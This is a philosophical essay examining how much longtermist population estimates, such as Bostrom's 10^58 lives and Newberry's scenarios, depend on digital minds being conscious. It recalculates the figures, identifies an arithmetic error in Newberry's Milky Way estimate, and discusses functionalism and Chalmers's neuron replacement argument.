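# How much longtermist estimates of the future depend on digital minds being conscious

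## Longtermism, emulated people and moral patients

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. In *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection by supporters and critics of the view, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) contrast it with familiar calls to plan for climate change or poverty decades ahead. A longtermist thinks that the right thing to do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a version of a stronger view, on which effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money or how a person chooses a career. For them, the far future can start as soon as a hundred years from now.

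Much of the case for longtermism rests on how many people could live in the future. Some longtermists put the number near 10^58, and nearly all of these people would be emulated brains or other beings that run on computers. Nobody knows whether such beings would feel anything. How much this uncertainty matters depends on what longtermists are counting and how they get from that count to a reason for acting today.

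### From many future lives to extinction risk

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, introduce the calculation with a lottery ticket. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of 0.01 × £300 = £3. The expected value of a choice is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The expected number of lives is the same sum, with the number of lives in each outcome in place of its value.

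If ten billion people live in each century, and humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years (10^7 centuries) or so for which the Earth stays habitable, this possibility alone contributes 0.001 × 10^7 × 10^10 = 10^14 expected lives. That is a hundred trillion, over 10,000 times the number of people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill also reach 10^14 by assuming that humanity lasts a million years, within the usual range for a mammal species, with ten billion lives per century. Both estimates include only biological humans on Earth.

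Now suppose that some project lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million:

10^14 lives × 10^-8 = 10^6 lives

The project saves a million lives in expectation, though it almost certainly changes nothing. In 99,999,999 cases out of 100 million, humanity survives or dies out just as it would have anyway. The whole million comes from the one remaining case, in which a hundred trillion people live who otherwise would not have. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving one life with antimalarial bednets at around $4,000, so saving a million lives that way would cost about $4 billion. If a longtermist could reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100 million for less than that, she would prefer to spend the money on the reduction.

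This calculation multiplies by the number of future lives. If that number is 10^58 instead of 10^14, which makes it 44 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger, the same small change in risk is worth 10^50 lives.

The multiplication can guide action only if some moral and factual premises hold. One is that a life matters equally whenever it takes place. Greaves and colleagues ask the reader to choose between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years, with no other consequences, and they think it clear that one should save the two. Another premise is that an action today can have lasting effects. Most effects may well fade or become impossible to predict, but extinction would last, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve a second time. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that gusts of wind push back and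 forth across a green until it drops into a hole, where it stays.

The most disputed premise concerns the value of adding people to the world. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of the lifetime welfare of every welfare subject who ever lives (Greaves 2023, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*). This view allows the calculation above to treat a future life that would otherwise never begin as equivalent to a life saved. The calculation also assumes that future lives are good on average, since a life with more misery than happiness would lower the total.

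Many people reject the total view. On a person-affecting view, we have reason to make people's lives go well but no comparable reason to bring new people into existence, so extinction is bad mainly for those who die in it. Someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness may also doubt that a larger population is better. Greaves and colleagues reply that such people should still be strong longtermists, because we can affect other lasting features of the world, such as the values that powerful AI systems end up with. That reply depends much less on how many people there will be. A figure like 10^58 therefore matters mainly to people who hold the total view or something close to it.

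There is some disagreement about how close to utilitarianism a person's views must be for her to value the far future so highly. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that a non-utilitarian can reach a similar answer. She may think that welfare includes relationships, character and the appreciation of beauty as well as pleasure. An enormous future is still enormously valuable if she gives each additional good life its full weight, however many others already exist, and does not discount lives for coming later. Greaves and MacAskill see more difficulty in how they treat very small chances of very large benefits, which they count as a controversial assumption that their argument may need.

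Longtermists usually speak of existential catastrophe, which covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of most of what the future could be worth. Greaves gives examples in which humanity survives: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a permanent totalitarian regime under which most future people live badly. She deliberately leaves the threshold vague. A loss of 90% of the future's expected value would qualify, and she thinks 50% would be a reasonable line too.

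Greaves does not count the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as a catastrophe in itself. If our descendants evolved into another species, or if artificial intelligence took our place, the result need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors had the properties that made humans special, which she takes to be intelligence and sentience. So the same event, machines inheriting the Earth and spreading to other stars, could be the fulfilment of humanity's prospects or the end of them, depending on whether there is anyone home in the machines. (She allows one exception: unfeeling machines might go on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives go well.)

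### Emulations, designed minds and digital beings

An emulation, or upload, is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the basic procedure as scanning the structure of a particular brain and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

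They distinguish this from a simulation, which mimics only a system's outward results. An emulation also mimics the internal chain of cause and effect that produces those results, at some chosen level of description. For example, software that runs programs written for an old computer reproduces the contents of the old machine's memory and the steps of its processor, but ignores the voltages in its circuits, which make no difference to the result. An emulated brain would likewise track some properties of neurons and their connections and leave out others. Because brains are noisy, the copy would not match the original exactly, but its behaviour should fall within the range expected of the original.

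According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the builders of a brain emulation would need only a complete enough record of the brain's parts and of the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, not an understanding of how the brain as a whole works. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that someone could therefore know everything about the components and still have no idea how they give rise to consciousness. They call software that models the states and dynamics of a brain a "brain emulator", and call it a "mind emulation" only if it is detailed and correct enough to produce the phenomenological effects of a mind, that is, what having a mind is like from the inside. Their workshop left aside whether a successful brain emulator would always be a mind emulation, along with the rest of the philosophy of mind.

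Nobody is close to building a human emulation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) lists three required capabilities: recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and running the model with a body of some kind. All three have improved a great deal since 2008. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans* now reproduce specific behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduce known circuit dynamics. But no method can record more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual neurons and spikes. Longtermist estimates concern what could exist over millions or billions of years, so present difficulties affect them little unless they prove permanent.

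Engineers write or train a designed artificial mind, rather than copying it from someone's brain. Google's language model LaMDA was built this way, though few would call it a mind. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe that it was sentient, but few experts agreed. A designed mind might think in ways quite unlike ours, which makes it harder to judge whether it is conscious by comparing it with humans. With an emulation, one can at least point to a person with the same organisation who certainly had experiences.

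Both kinds are digital beings, a term that covers any emulation or designed artificial mind run on a computer, whether or not it is conscious. They can be counted together because both need computing hardware and energy, whereas a biological person needs food, air and a habitable planet. Greaves and MacAskill note that digital beings would be easier to sustain on very long journeys through space, could live in a much wider range of environments, and could turn energy into conscious life more efficiently. A given star could therefore support far more digital beings than biological people. The estimates usually count digital lives, meaning human-length lives lived by digital beings, which can be compared with biological lives of the same length.

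### Consciousness, sentience and moral status

*Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, distinguishes three ideas that people tend to confuse when they discuss whether a digital being would "really" be someone.

A being is conscious if it has experiences, such as seeing red or feeling the wind on its face. There is something it is like to be a conscious being, but as far as anyone can tell, there is nothing it is like to be a rock. Consciousness in this sense is separate from intelligence. 80,000 Hours points out that an AI system could be better than a mouse at most tasks and still be less likely to have feelings.

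Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure, pain, anxiety or excitement. Every sentient being is conscious, but some conscious beings may not be sentient. One can imagine a being that experiences colours and warmth but is indifferent to all of it. It is hard to say how anyone could benefit or harm such a being.

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient, but a painting, which matters because people care about it, is not. Whether something is a moral patient is an ethical question, while whether it is conscious or sentient is a factual one, though hard to answer. How these questions are connected is disputed. 80,000 Hours thinks it most plausible that any being with good or bad experiences deserves moral concern. Some philosophers think consciousness is enough, even without good or bad feelings.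 Others think consciousness is not necessary, because a being with its own goals and desires could be worse off when they are frustrated, even if it does not feel the frustration.

### What a count of lives takes for granted

Bostrom estimates how many digital lives a civilisation could create by dividing the computing power it could draw from the stars within its reach by the computing power needed to simulate one human life. The result is the number of human-sized programs the hardware could run. Treating it as a number of lives worth creating requires assuming that the programs have experiences, that their lives are good, and that these lives count morally as ours do. Bostrom states some of these assumptions. He writes of simulated minds with experiences indistinguishable from typical human ones, and he calls it a weak assumption that their lives would be worthwhile, because most people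 think that present human lives are. But he is assuming that the programs are conscious, and the physics and computer science behind his estimate could be right even if they were not.

The same step can be easy to miss in other papers. Greaves and MacAskill explain in a footnote that by "human" they mean *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson lets readers take "people" to mean either only humans or a much larger class of moral patients. Both definitions are careful, and Greaves and MacAskill argue openly that digital beings could be conscious. But when someone quotes the total alone, "10^58 lives" sounds like a fact about astronomy and engineering, and a reader who hasn't seen the footnote can't tell that it also depends on a theory of consciousness.

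The mistake could also be practical. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that humanity might one day choose to replace its biological members with digital uploads. If the uploads were not conscious, they might go on talking, working and reporting that they felt fine, with no conscious person left to notice the error.

Whether digital lives belong in longtermist estimates of the future depends partly on whether digital beings would be conscious. Functionalists, who hold that mental states depend on what a system's parts do and not on what they are made of, can include faithful emulations because they would be conscious. Biological naturalists, who hold that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that computation alone does not supply, would count only the biological lives. A longtermist can accept this and reply that there would be enough biological lives to support the argument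 on their own. Someone who is unsure can weight the digital lives by the probability that they would be conscious. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *digital minds are most of what matters*, makes a similar point about whether digital minds are possible at all. It argues that so many could exist that they make up roughly all of the expected (probability-weighted) number of future minds, even for someone who is pretty sure that there will never be any. Those who think that goals alone can make a being a moral patient may find value even in a future of digital beings that feel nothing.

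## How the figure of 10^58 lives is reached, and what is left without digital lives

The figure of 10^58 lives comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He had made similar estimates in 2003 and 2013, each time giving one number for digital lives and a much smaller one for biological lives. In 2014 the biological number was 10^35. Someone who thinks digital beings could never be conscious might conclude that only one in every 10^23 of the lives remains.

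Bostrom assumes that digital beings use all the light from every star within reach, while biological people use almost none of it. This assumption accounts for most of the gap between his estimates with and without digital lives, and the gap would shrink if both kinds of being had the same resources.

### The 2003 estimate

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom asked how many lives humanity loses for every century that it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups that includes the Milky Way. He started from three rough numbers. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars. According to an unpublished manuscript by R. J. Bradbury, a civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could get 10^42 computer operations per second out of each star. The human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second, or fewer. So:

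10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second = 10^55 operations per second

10^55 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds running at once

At ordinary speed a mind takes a century to live a hundred-year life, so this comes to 10^38 lives per century, or roughly 10^29 per second. Bostrom thought that simulating the minds' surroundings well enough to give them normal human experiences would add little to the computing power needed. Milan Ćirković had derived a higher estimate, 10^46 lives per century, from the rate at which entropy increases. Bostrom set it aside because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the lost entropy, and he wanted a lower bound.

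Bostrom then gave a more cautious figure that counts only biological humans. If each star could support 10^10 of them, slightly more than are alive today, the supercluster could hold 10^23 at a time. This is 10^15 times fewer than the digital figure, but more than ten trillion potential lives would still be lost for every second of delay.

Bostrom wrote that the exact numbers do not matter, only that they are huge. That is true for his main conclusion, even if digital beings feel nothing. He argued that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify delaying space colonization by more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and 1% of a billion years is ten million. The number of lives per century appears on both sides of that comparison and cancels out. A utilitarian who counts only biological people should therefore prefer safety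 to speed just as strongly as one who counts emulations. The number does matter when she compares reducing the risk with something of fixed value, such as buying bednets.

### Dividing operations by operations per life

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated totals instead of rates, this time for the whole accessible universe. He put the biological total at 10^34 years of life or more, which is 10^32 lives of a hundred years. For emulated brains he gave at least 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 lives. The emulated figure was 10^20 times the biological one, up from 10^15 times in his earlier estimate.

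The 2014 estimate starts with the number of stars that humanity could reach using self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find on the way. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so the slower the probes, the fewer stars they could ever reach. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, put the number of reachable stars at between 10^18 and 10^20, provided that no other civilisation claims them. The higher number requires probes that travel close to the speed of light.

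In his book Bostrom imagines a Dyson sphere around every one of these stars, that is, a structure of solar collectors that captures most of the star's output. The light powers computers, and the computers run emulations. The calculation has five steps:

One star: 10^47 operations per second

All the stars: 10^47 × 10^20 = 10^67 operations per second

All the stars over their lifetimes: 10^67 × 10^18 seconds = 10^85 operations

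One emulated life: 10^18 operations per second × 3 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 10^27 operations

Emulated lives: 10^85 ÷ 10^27 = 10^58

A hundred years is about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so an emulated life takes about 3 × 10^27 operations, and 10^85 operations are enough for about 3 × 10^57 lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10^58. The speed of an emulation doesn't change the total. One that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would get through a century of experience in about five weeks, but it would use the same number of operations. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on this part of the book, gives only the result, that 10^85 operations are equivalent to 10^58 emulated lives.

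Bostrom's figure of 10^58, which he calls conservative, makes a bold assumption about engineering but leaves out several ways a civilisation could compute more. By the laws of thermodynamics, erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules (the Landauer limit). The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, enough for 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second, which is almost exactly Bostrom's figure for one star. He therefore assumes computers that run at the physical limit for that temperature and use all of a star's light. A civilisation could get around this limit by waiting for the universe to cool, since computing would then take less energy. It could also use reversible computation, which avoids erasing bits, or find energy that stars do not radiate.

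The computing power needed to run one emulation is also uncertain. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an encyclopedia-style article on the resources humanity might reach, assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each and 100 operations per second per synapse, or 10^16 operations per second. The article calls this estimate "handwavy" and doubts that 100 operations per second could faithfully simulate a synapse. It also puts the computing power of a star at 10^42 operations per second, as Bostrom did in 2003, and the number of reachable stars at 4 × 10^20. With these inputs, 4 × 10^46 emulations could run at once, compared with 10^49 using Bostrom's 2014 inputs.

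If a faithful emulation needed 10^22 operations per second instead of 10^18, Bostrom's total would fall from 10^58 to 10^54 lives. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation would need to have experiences, and people who agree that digital beings can be conscious may still disagree about this. The figure of 10^58 therefore depends on a guess about consciousness as well as about computers, even for people who accept that digital beings can be conscious.

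### Why 10^35 and 10^58 are not like for like

Bostrom reached the biological number in a completely different way. He supposed that one star in ten has a planet that people could live on, if necessary after making it habitable, and that each such planet would be home to a billion people for a billion years:

10^20 stars × 0.1 × 10^9 people × 10^7 centuries = 10^35 lives

A billion people is an eighth of the Earth's present population. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, points out that this is smaller than almost every published estimate of how many people the Earth can support, and that the Solar System could support many orders of magnitude more. The calculation also assumes that nobody lives around nine in ten stars, so the average is only 100 million people per star.

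In the digital calculation, each star supports 10^47 ÷ 10^18 = 10^29 emulations at a time, so each emulation runs on about 4 milliwatts of the star's output. In the biological calculation, only one star in ten has a habitable planet, and even around those stars there are 4 × 10^17 watts of starlight for every person, more than twice the sunlight that falls on the whole Earth. Nearly all of that starlight goes off into space.

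Averaged over all stars, there are 10^21 times as many emulations as people at any one time. The rest of the factor of 10^23 comes from time and rounding. The stars power computers for 10^18 seconds, or about 30 billion years, while the planets stay inhabited for only one billion, which adds a factor of 30. Rounding adds a factor of about 3.

Part of the factor of 10^21 reflects a real advantage of digital beings, since Bostrom's need only 4 milliwatts each. A human body uses about 100 watts, so if crops turn 1% of sunlight into food, each person needs roughly 10,000 watts of sunlight. A star like the Sun could then feed 4 × 10^22 people, and Bostrom's digital beings would outnumber them by 2.5 million to one. The remaining factor of 4 × 10^14 comes from starlight that Bostrom's biological people leave unused.

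The estimate of 4 × 10^22 people is probably too generous. It allows no energy for anything except food, and the people's bodies alone would weigh about two fifths as much as the Earth, not counting the material needed to house them. Materials might therefore run out before sunlight did. But only a very severe shortage would bring the number of people per star down to 100 million.

Bostrom writes that 10^35 greatly underestimates the number of possible biological lives, because a civilisation could take apart uninhabitable planets and use the material to build new homes. These could be O'Neill cylinders, huge rotating habitats that the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in the 1970s. People would live on the inner surface, and the rotation would take the place of gravity. With such habitats, Bostrom thinks the number of biological lives might be about 10^43.

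Spread over 10^20 stars and a billion years, 10^43 lives means 10^16 people around each star at any time, about a million times the present world population. Each would still have 40 billion watts of starlight, as much as forty large power stations produce, so this figure also leaves out most of what biological people could do with the same resources. It is still a hundred million times higher than the 10^35 that people usually quote beside 10^58. Bostrom and colleagues, for example, mention only those two figures, although they describe the 10^35 people as living in habitats that advanced engineering would create.

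### Newberry's scenarios

Newberry also objects that Bostrom's figures concern how many people *could* live, while longtermists need the expected number. He therefore sets out four scenarios, in which humanity stays on Earth, settles the Solar System, settles the Milky Way, or reaches other galaxies. For each, he estimates how long humanity would last and how many people would live per century. Readers can then weight the scenarios by how likely they think each one is. Greaves and MacAskill draw on his work for three smaller estimates.

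His method allows for more biological people than Bostrom's, because he assumes they can use starlight. For the Earth he reaches about 10^14 lives by Greaves and MacAskill's method, but with 11 billion people per century, the United Nations projection for 2100. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so he multiplies 11 billion by two billion and gets about 2 × 10^19 people in the Solar System. Most of them would live in artificial habitats in space, since planets have little surface and their gravity makes building harder.

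Newberry assumes that a civilisation across the Solar System is equally likely to last any length of time from a million years to five billion, when the Sun runs out of hydrogen, so its average lifespan is 2.5 billion years. For a civilisation across the Milky Way, the limit is ten trillion years, when new stars will have almost stopped forming. The average would be five trillion years, but he halves it to 2.5 trillion to allow for the chance that the vacuum of space is unstable and will one day collapse.

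Newberry's digital estimates assume that a digital person would need about 20 watts, the same as a human brain, and that 1% of the available light could go to digital people. Both assumptions are far more modest than Bostrom's. Newberry's digital people each need about 5,000 times as much power as Bostrom's emulations, and together they use a hundredth as large a share of a star's light.

Rounded to orders of magnitude, Newberry's published estimates are as follows.

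| Scenario | Biological people per century | Total biological lives | Digital people per century | Total digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^10 | 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^19 | 10^27 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^25 | 10^36 | 10^34 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe | 10^35 | 10^45 | 10^44 | 10^54 |

The affectable universe, the region we could still influence at least in principle, contains about 20 billion galaxies. The scenarios are conditional, so 10^54 is the number of digital lives if humanity settles other galaxies and digital people get the resources.

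### An error in the Milky Way estimate

The efficiency ratio, k, is the number of digital lives that the same resources support for each biological life. Dividing the table's figure for digital people per century by its figure for biological people per century gives k. For the Earth, k is 10^14 ÷ 10^10 = 10^4, and for the Solar System it is 10^23 ÷ 10^19 = 10^4. For the Milky Way, it is 10^34 ÷ 10^25 = 10^9, and it is also 10^9 for the affectable universe.

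Newberry gets from the Solar System to the Milky Way by multiplying the figures for both kinds of people by the number of stars. That number cancels when one divides, so k must be the same in both rows and should not jump.

The mistake is in the biological figure. Newberry's text has about 20 quintillion (2 × 10^19) people in the Solar System, and he uses 10^11 stars in the Milky Way. The product is:

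2 × 10^19 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^30 people per century

He gives 10^25, which is 200,000 times smaller. The digital figure, 10^23 × 10^11 = 10^34, is correct. He then multiplies the Milky Way's population by the number of galaxies, so the error carries over to the affectable universe, where the biological figure should be about 10^40 people per century, not 10^35.

With the corrected figure, k is about 10^4 in all four scenarios. Comparing how much sunlight each kind of person uses gives about the same answer. About 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth, or 16 million watts for each of 11 billion people. A digital person who needs 20 watts, with 1% of the light available to them, uses 2,000 watts of sunlight, so the ratio is 8,000. Yet in his worked example at the end, Newberry sets k, the efficiency of digital lives relative to biological ones, at 10^9, the ratio in the two faulty rows.

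Newberry describes the report as a working draft that probably contains errors, and it has several smaller ones. He gives the power of a digital person as 20 watts in the text but divides by 12 in a footnote. He puts the sunlight that reaches the Earth at 1,730 terawatts and then takes 1% of it, but 1,730 terawatts is already about 1% of the true amount, and his footnote has the right figure. He says humanity would settle an average of 4 billion galaxies when he counts biological people and 8 billion when he counts digital ones, but his assumption that every number from about 80 to 20 billion is equally likely makes the average 10 billion. He also gives the expected lifespan of a civilisation spread across many galaxies as 50 trillion years, although he says it would be the same as in the Milky Way, which he put at 2.5 trillion. Most of these errors change a result by less than a factor of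 ten, and the one in the lifespan changes it by a factor of twenty, all far less than the factor of 200,000.

### How much the efficiency ratio matters

Newberry combines the two kinds of life with a simple rule. Let N be the number of lives there would be if biological people had all the resources, and let f be the fraction of resources that goes to digital people instead. Then:

total lives = N × [(1 − f) + f × k]

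When k is 10^9, digital people would live 99.9% of all lives even if they received only a millionth of all resources. When k is 10^4, the same share would give them only 1% of all lives, and they would need about one ten-thousandth of the resources to live as many lives as biological people. Newberry's slip therefore makes his estimates look far more dependent on digital minds than his own assumptions imply.

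The result of his example at the end of the report also doesn't follow from the printed inputs. He imagines a very cautious reader who gives settling the Solar System a chance of one in 10,000, gives the larger scenarios no chance at all, and expects only a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital people. He reports that this reader should still expect 10^28 lives. But a one in 10,000 chance of 10^27 biological lives gives 10^23 expected lives, and a trillionth of the resources going to digital people, with k at 10^9, adds only a tenth of a percent to that.

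Newberry's estimate comes from a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly draws its inputs at random from ranges and averages the results. If the ranges were very wide, a few extreme draws could have pulled the average up to 10^28. The estimate would then depend mainly on the most extreme values of k in the model, which would make it a weak guide to what a sceptic should believe.

Even 10^4 is not a firm value for k. It would change a great deal if either kind of person turned out to need less light than Newberry assumes. He notes that some estimates of how many people the Earth could support run to thousands of billions. At 10,000 watts of sunlight per person, the rough figure from above, the number would be 17 trillion. Meanwhile digital beings might be as efficient as Bostrom's emulations, which need only 4 milliwatts. Combining these possibilities gives four values of k:

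| | Digital being accounts for 2,000 watts of light (Newberry) | Digital being accounts for 4 milliwatts of light (Bostrom 2014) |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological person has 16 million watts (Newberry)** | 8,000 | 4 × 10^9 |
| **Biological person has 10,000 watts (food only)** | 5 | 2.5 × 10^6 |

If future farming were good enough and computers were only about as efficient as brains, k would take its lowest value, and almost nothing would be lost by having biological people instead of digital ones. The highest value is close to Newberry's 10^9, though he reached that number by a different route. So k could lie anywhere within a range of about nine orders of magnitude. Efficient computers seem the likelier development over billions of years, because nothing in physics ties a computer to the brain's 20 watts, whereas a human body has to eat. This favours the right-hand column. But all four values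 are far smaller than the 10^23 obtained by dividing Bostrom's figures.

### What remains without digital lives

Digital lives might drop out of the total in two ways. Humanity might decide that digital beings are not conscious and give their share of the resources to biological people. In Newberry's rule, f is then zero and N lives remain. Alternatively, humanity might build digital beings that are not conscious, perhaps in the mistaken belief that they are. These would still use their share of the resources, leaving only N × (1 − f) lives, or one thousandth of N if that share were 99.9%.

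The table below follows the more favourable case, in which all resources go to biological people. It also includes a version of Bostrom's 2014 estimate with Newberry's 2 × 10^19 biological people living around each star for as long as the stars power Bostrom's computers. For Newberry's larger scenarios, the table gives both his printed figures and recalculated ones. The recalculated figures assume 2 × 10^19 biological and 2 × 10^23 digital people per star system, 10^11 stars per galaxy, 10 billion galaxies, and durations of 2.5 billion years in the Solar System and 2.5 trillion years beyond it.

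| Estimate | Digital lives | Biological lives | Falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2003, Virgo Supercluster, per century | 10^38 | 10^23 | 10^15 |
| Bostrom 2013, accessible universe | 10^52 | 10^32 | 10^20 |
| Bostrom 2014, people on planets | 10^58 | 10^35 | 10^23 |
| Bostrom 2014, people in artificial habitats | 10^58 | 10^43 | 10^15 |
| Bostrom 2014, with Newberry's biological population per star | 10^58 | 6 × 10^47 | about 10^10 |
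| Newberry, Earth | 10^18 | 10^14 | 10^4 |
| Newberry, Solar System, as printed | 10^30 | 10^27 | 10^3 |
| Newberry, Solar System, recalculated | 5 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^4 |
| Newberry, Milky Way, as printed | 10^45 | 10^36 | 10^9 |
| Newberry, Milky Way, recalculated | 5 × 10^44 | 5 × 10^40 | 10^4 |
| Newberry, affectable universe, as printed | 10^54 | 10^45 | 10^9 |
| Newberry, affectable universe, recalculated | 5 × 10^54 | 5 × 10^50 | 10^4 |

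## The view that digital beings would be conscious and should be counted

Estimates that count digital lives assume that a computer can have experiences if it runs the right program. The main support for this assumption is functionalism.

### Why the material might not matter

Functionalists hold that what makes a state pain is its causes and effects. An injury, for example, sets off activity in a person's nerves that grabs her attention, makes her want it to stop, and leads her to pull her hand away. An octopus has a very different nervous system, but it could also be in pain if something inside it had the same causes and effects. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that one kind of mental state can occur in many physically different systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, this idea was a premise in the most influential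 argument against identifying mental states with brain states, and in early arguments for functionalism. If the idea is right, a program that reproduced the whole pattern of causes and effects could be in pain as well.

Greaves and MacAskill rely on this view when they write that the leading theories in philosophy of mind allow consciousness to exist in digital form. They cite the philosophers David Lewis and David Chalmers, and say that seventy years of rapid progress in computing make digital sentience a realistic prospect. The phrase "leading theories" overstates the agreement among philosophers. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, who disagree among themselves about which theories are plausible, point out that some theories make digital minds impossible, others make them possible, and many don't settle the question. But Greaves and MacAskill need only the weaker claim that nobody should be nearly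 certain that digital beings will never be conscious, and Mogensen and his co-authors also think the question is too uncertain to set digital minds aside.

Some functionalists argue from the case of aliens. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that creatures with sophisticated behaviour have plausibly evolved in many different materials across the observable universe, and that it would be a strange coincidence if only those built like us were conscious. A sceptic can reply that this assumes the aliens behave as they do because they are conscious, which is what she doubts. Chalmers's argument instead starts from a person who is certainly conscious.

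### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle of organizational invariance, according to which any two systems with the same functional organisation, in corresponding states, have exactly the same experiences. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and on outside inputs. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

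He argues by supposing the opposite, that a being called Robot could have a silicon brain with the same organisation as a person's but no experiences at all. We can construct a series of intermediate cases between the person and Robot. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to electrical and chemical signals just as the neuron did. Then they replace a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. They continue until no neurons are left. At every stage the organisation stays the same, and so does everything the person says and does.

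The person was conscious and Robot, by assumption, is not. So the experiences must either vanish suddenly at some stage or fade away gradually.

If conscious experiences vanish suddenly, replacing a single neuron eliminates all of a person's vivid experience, and putting the neuron back restores it. Chalmers finds this very implausible because known fundamental laws of nature have no such discontinuities, and any particular point for the change would be arbitrary.

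If the experiences fade, there must be someone halfway along whose experiences are faint but not yet gone. Chalmers calls him Joe and puts him at a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise, because he is organised like someone who sees bright colours and hears a roar. But he sees a tepid pink and hears a distant rumble. Joe is conscious, rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing and can never find out. When a person falls asleep, her abilities fade along with her experiences, but Joe's abilities are unchanged.

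Chalmers concludes that the experiences most plausibly persist without fading throughout the series, and that Robot is therefore conscious.

The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises with horror that he is going blind as chips replace his neurons, but hears his own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could have this horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing what they did before, when the patient was enjoying the game, and the chips only do what the missing neurons would have done.

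Chalmers extends the series from replacing neurons with chips to running a program on an ordinary computer, which has no separate physical part for each neuron. Tiny people replace the neurons one by one, then take on each other's tasks and keep written records, until a single worker does everything by updating marks on paper. (This resembles Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment intended to show that following rules is not enough for understanding.) At each step, the question is again whether experience vanishes, fades or persists. The worker's own experiences don't matter here, since he is only a means by which one set of marks affects another. Applying the argument to emulations requires this extension, but people who think that experience depends on a particular physical structure will resist it more strongly than the replacement of neurons with chips.

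The argument leaves open whether Robot's experiences are like ours, and a count of worthwhile lives depends on this too. If an emulation praised and sought out what was agony to it, its life would lower the total. Chalmers addresses this question with another thought experiment. Suppose a silicon circuit would make someone see blue where her own neurons make her see red. Surgeons install the circuit beside the neurons, with a switch between them. Each time they flip the switch, the apple on her desk looks a different colour to her, but she notices nothing, because her organisation is the same in both positions. Chalmers thinks it very implausible that someone paying full attention could miss such a striking change.

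Chalmers admits that the thought experiment doesn't strictly rule out that speed affects the character of experience, because a circuit that runs much faster or slower than a brain can't simply be switched in. This gap matters for emulations, but he considers such an effect arbitrary and unlikely. He used to think the switching argument was the stronger of the two, but has since changed his mind.

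Neither argument depends on consciousness being nothing more than functional organisation. Chalmers claims only that, given the laws of nature, a copy with the same functional organisation as a conscious being would also be conscious, and he accepts that an unconscious copy is conceivable. So someone who believes that experience is something beyond the physical world can still expect emulations to be conscious.

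### Whether anything else could do a neuron's job

The surgeons need a chip that does everything a neuron does. The main objection is that there may be no such chip, because what a neuron does may depend on its chemistry.

*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao 2022) argues that neuroscience has made this worry more serious since philosophers first discussed multiple realizability in the 1960s. Neurons do much more than send all-or-nothing electrical pulses. They also respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through tissue. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, help to regulate the connections between neurons. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, is also a signal, so supplying the brain with energy and processing information are parts of the same activity. The more functions a part has, the fewer materials can perform them all. Cao observes that no function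 of the brain depends on its greyish-pink colour, but that a working duplicate probably could not be green.

Chalmers's answer is that his principle concerns systems with the same organisation, so it isn't refuted if silicon can't have a brain's organisation. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle. But this answer doesn't help longtermists much, because their estimates depend on digital beings existing. If nothing digital could ever have the organisation of a human brain, the principle would be true, but there would be no emulations for it to apply to.

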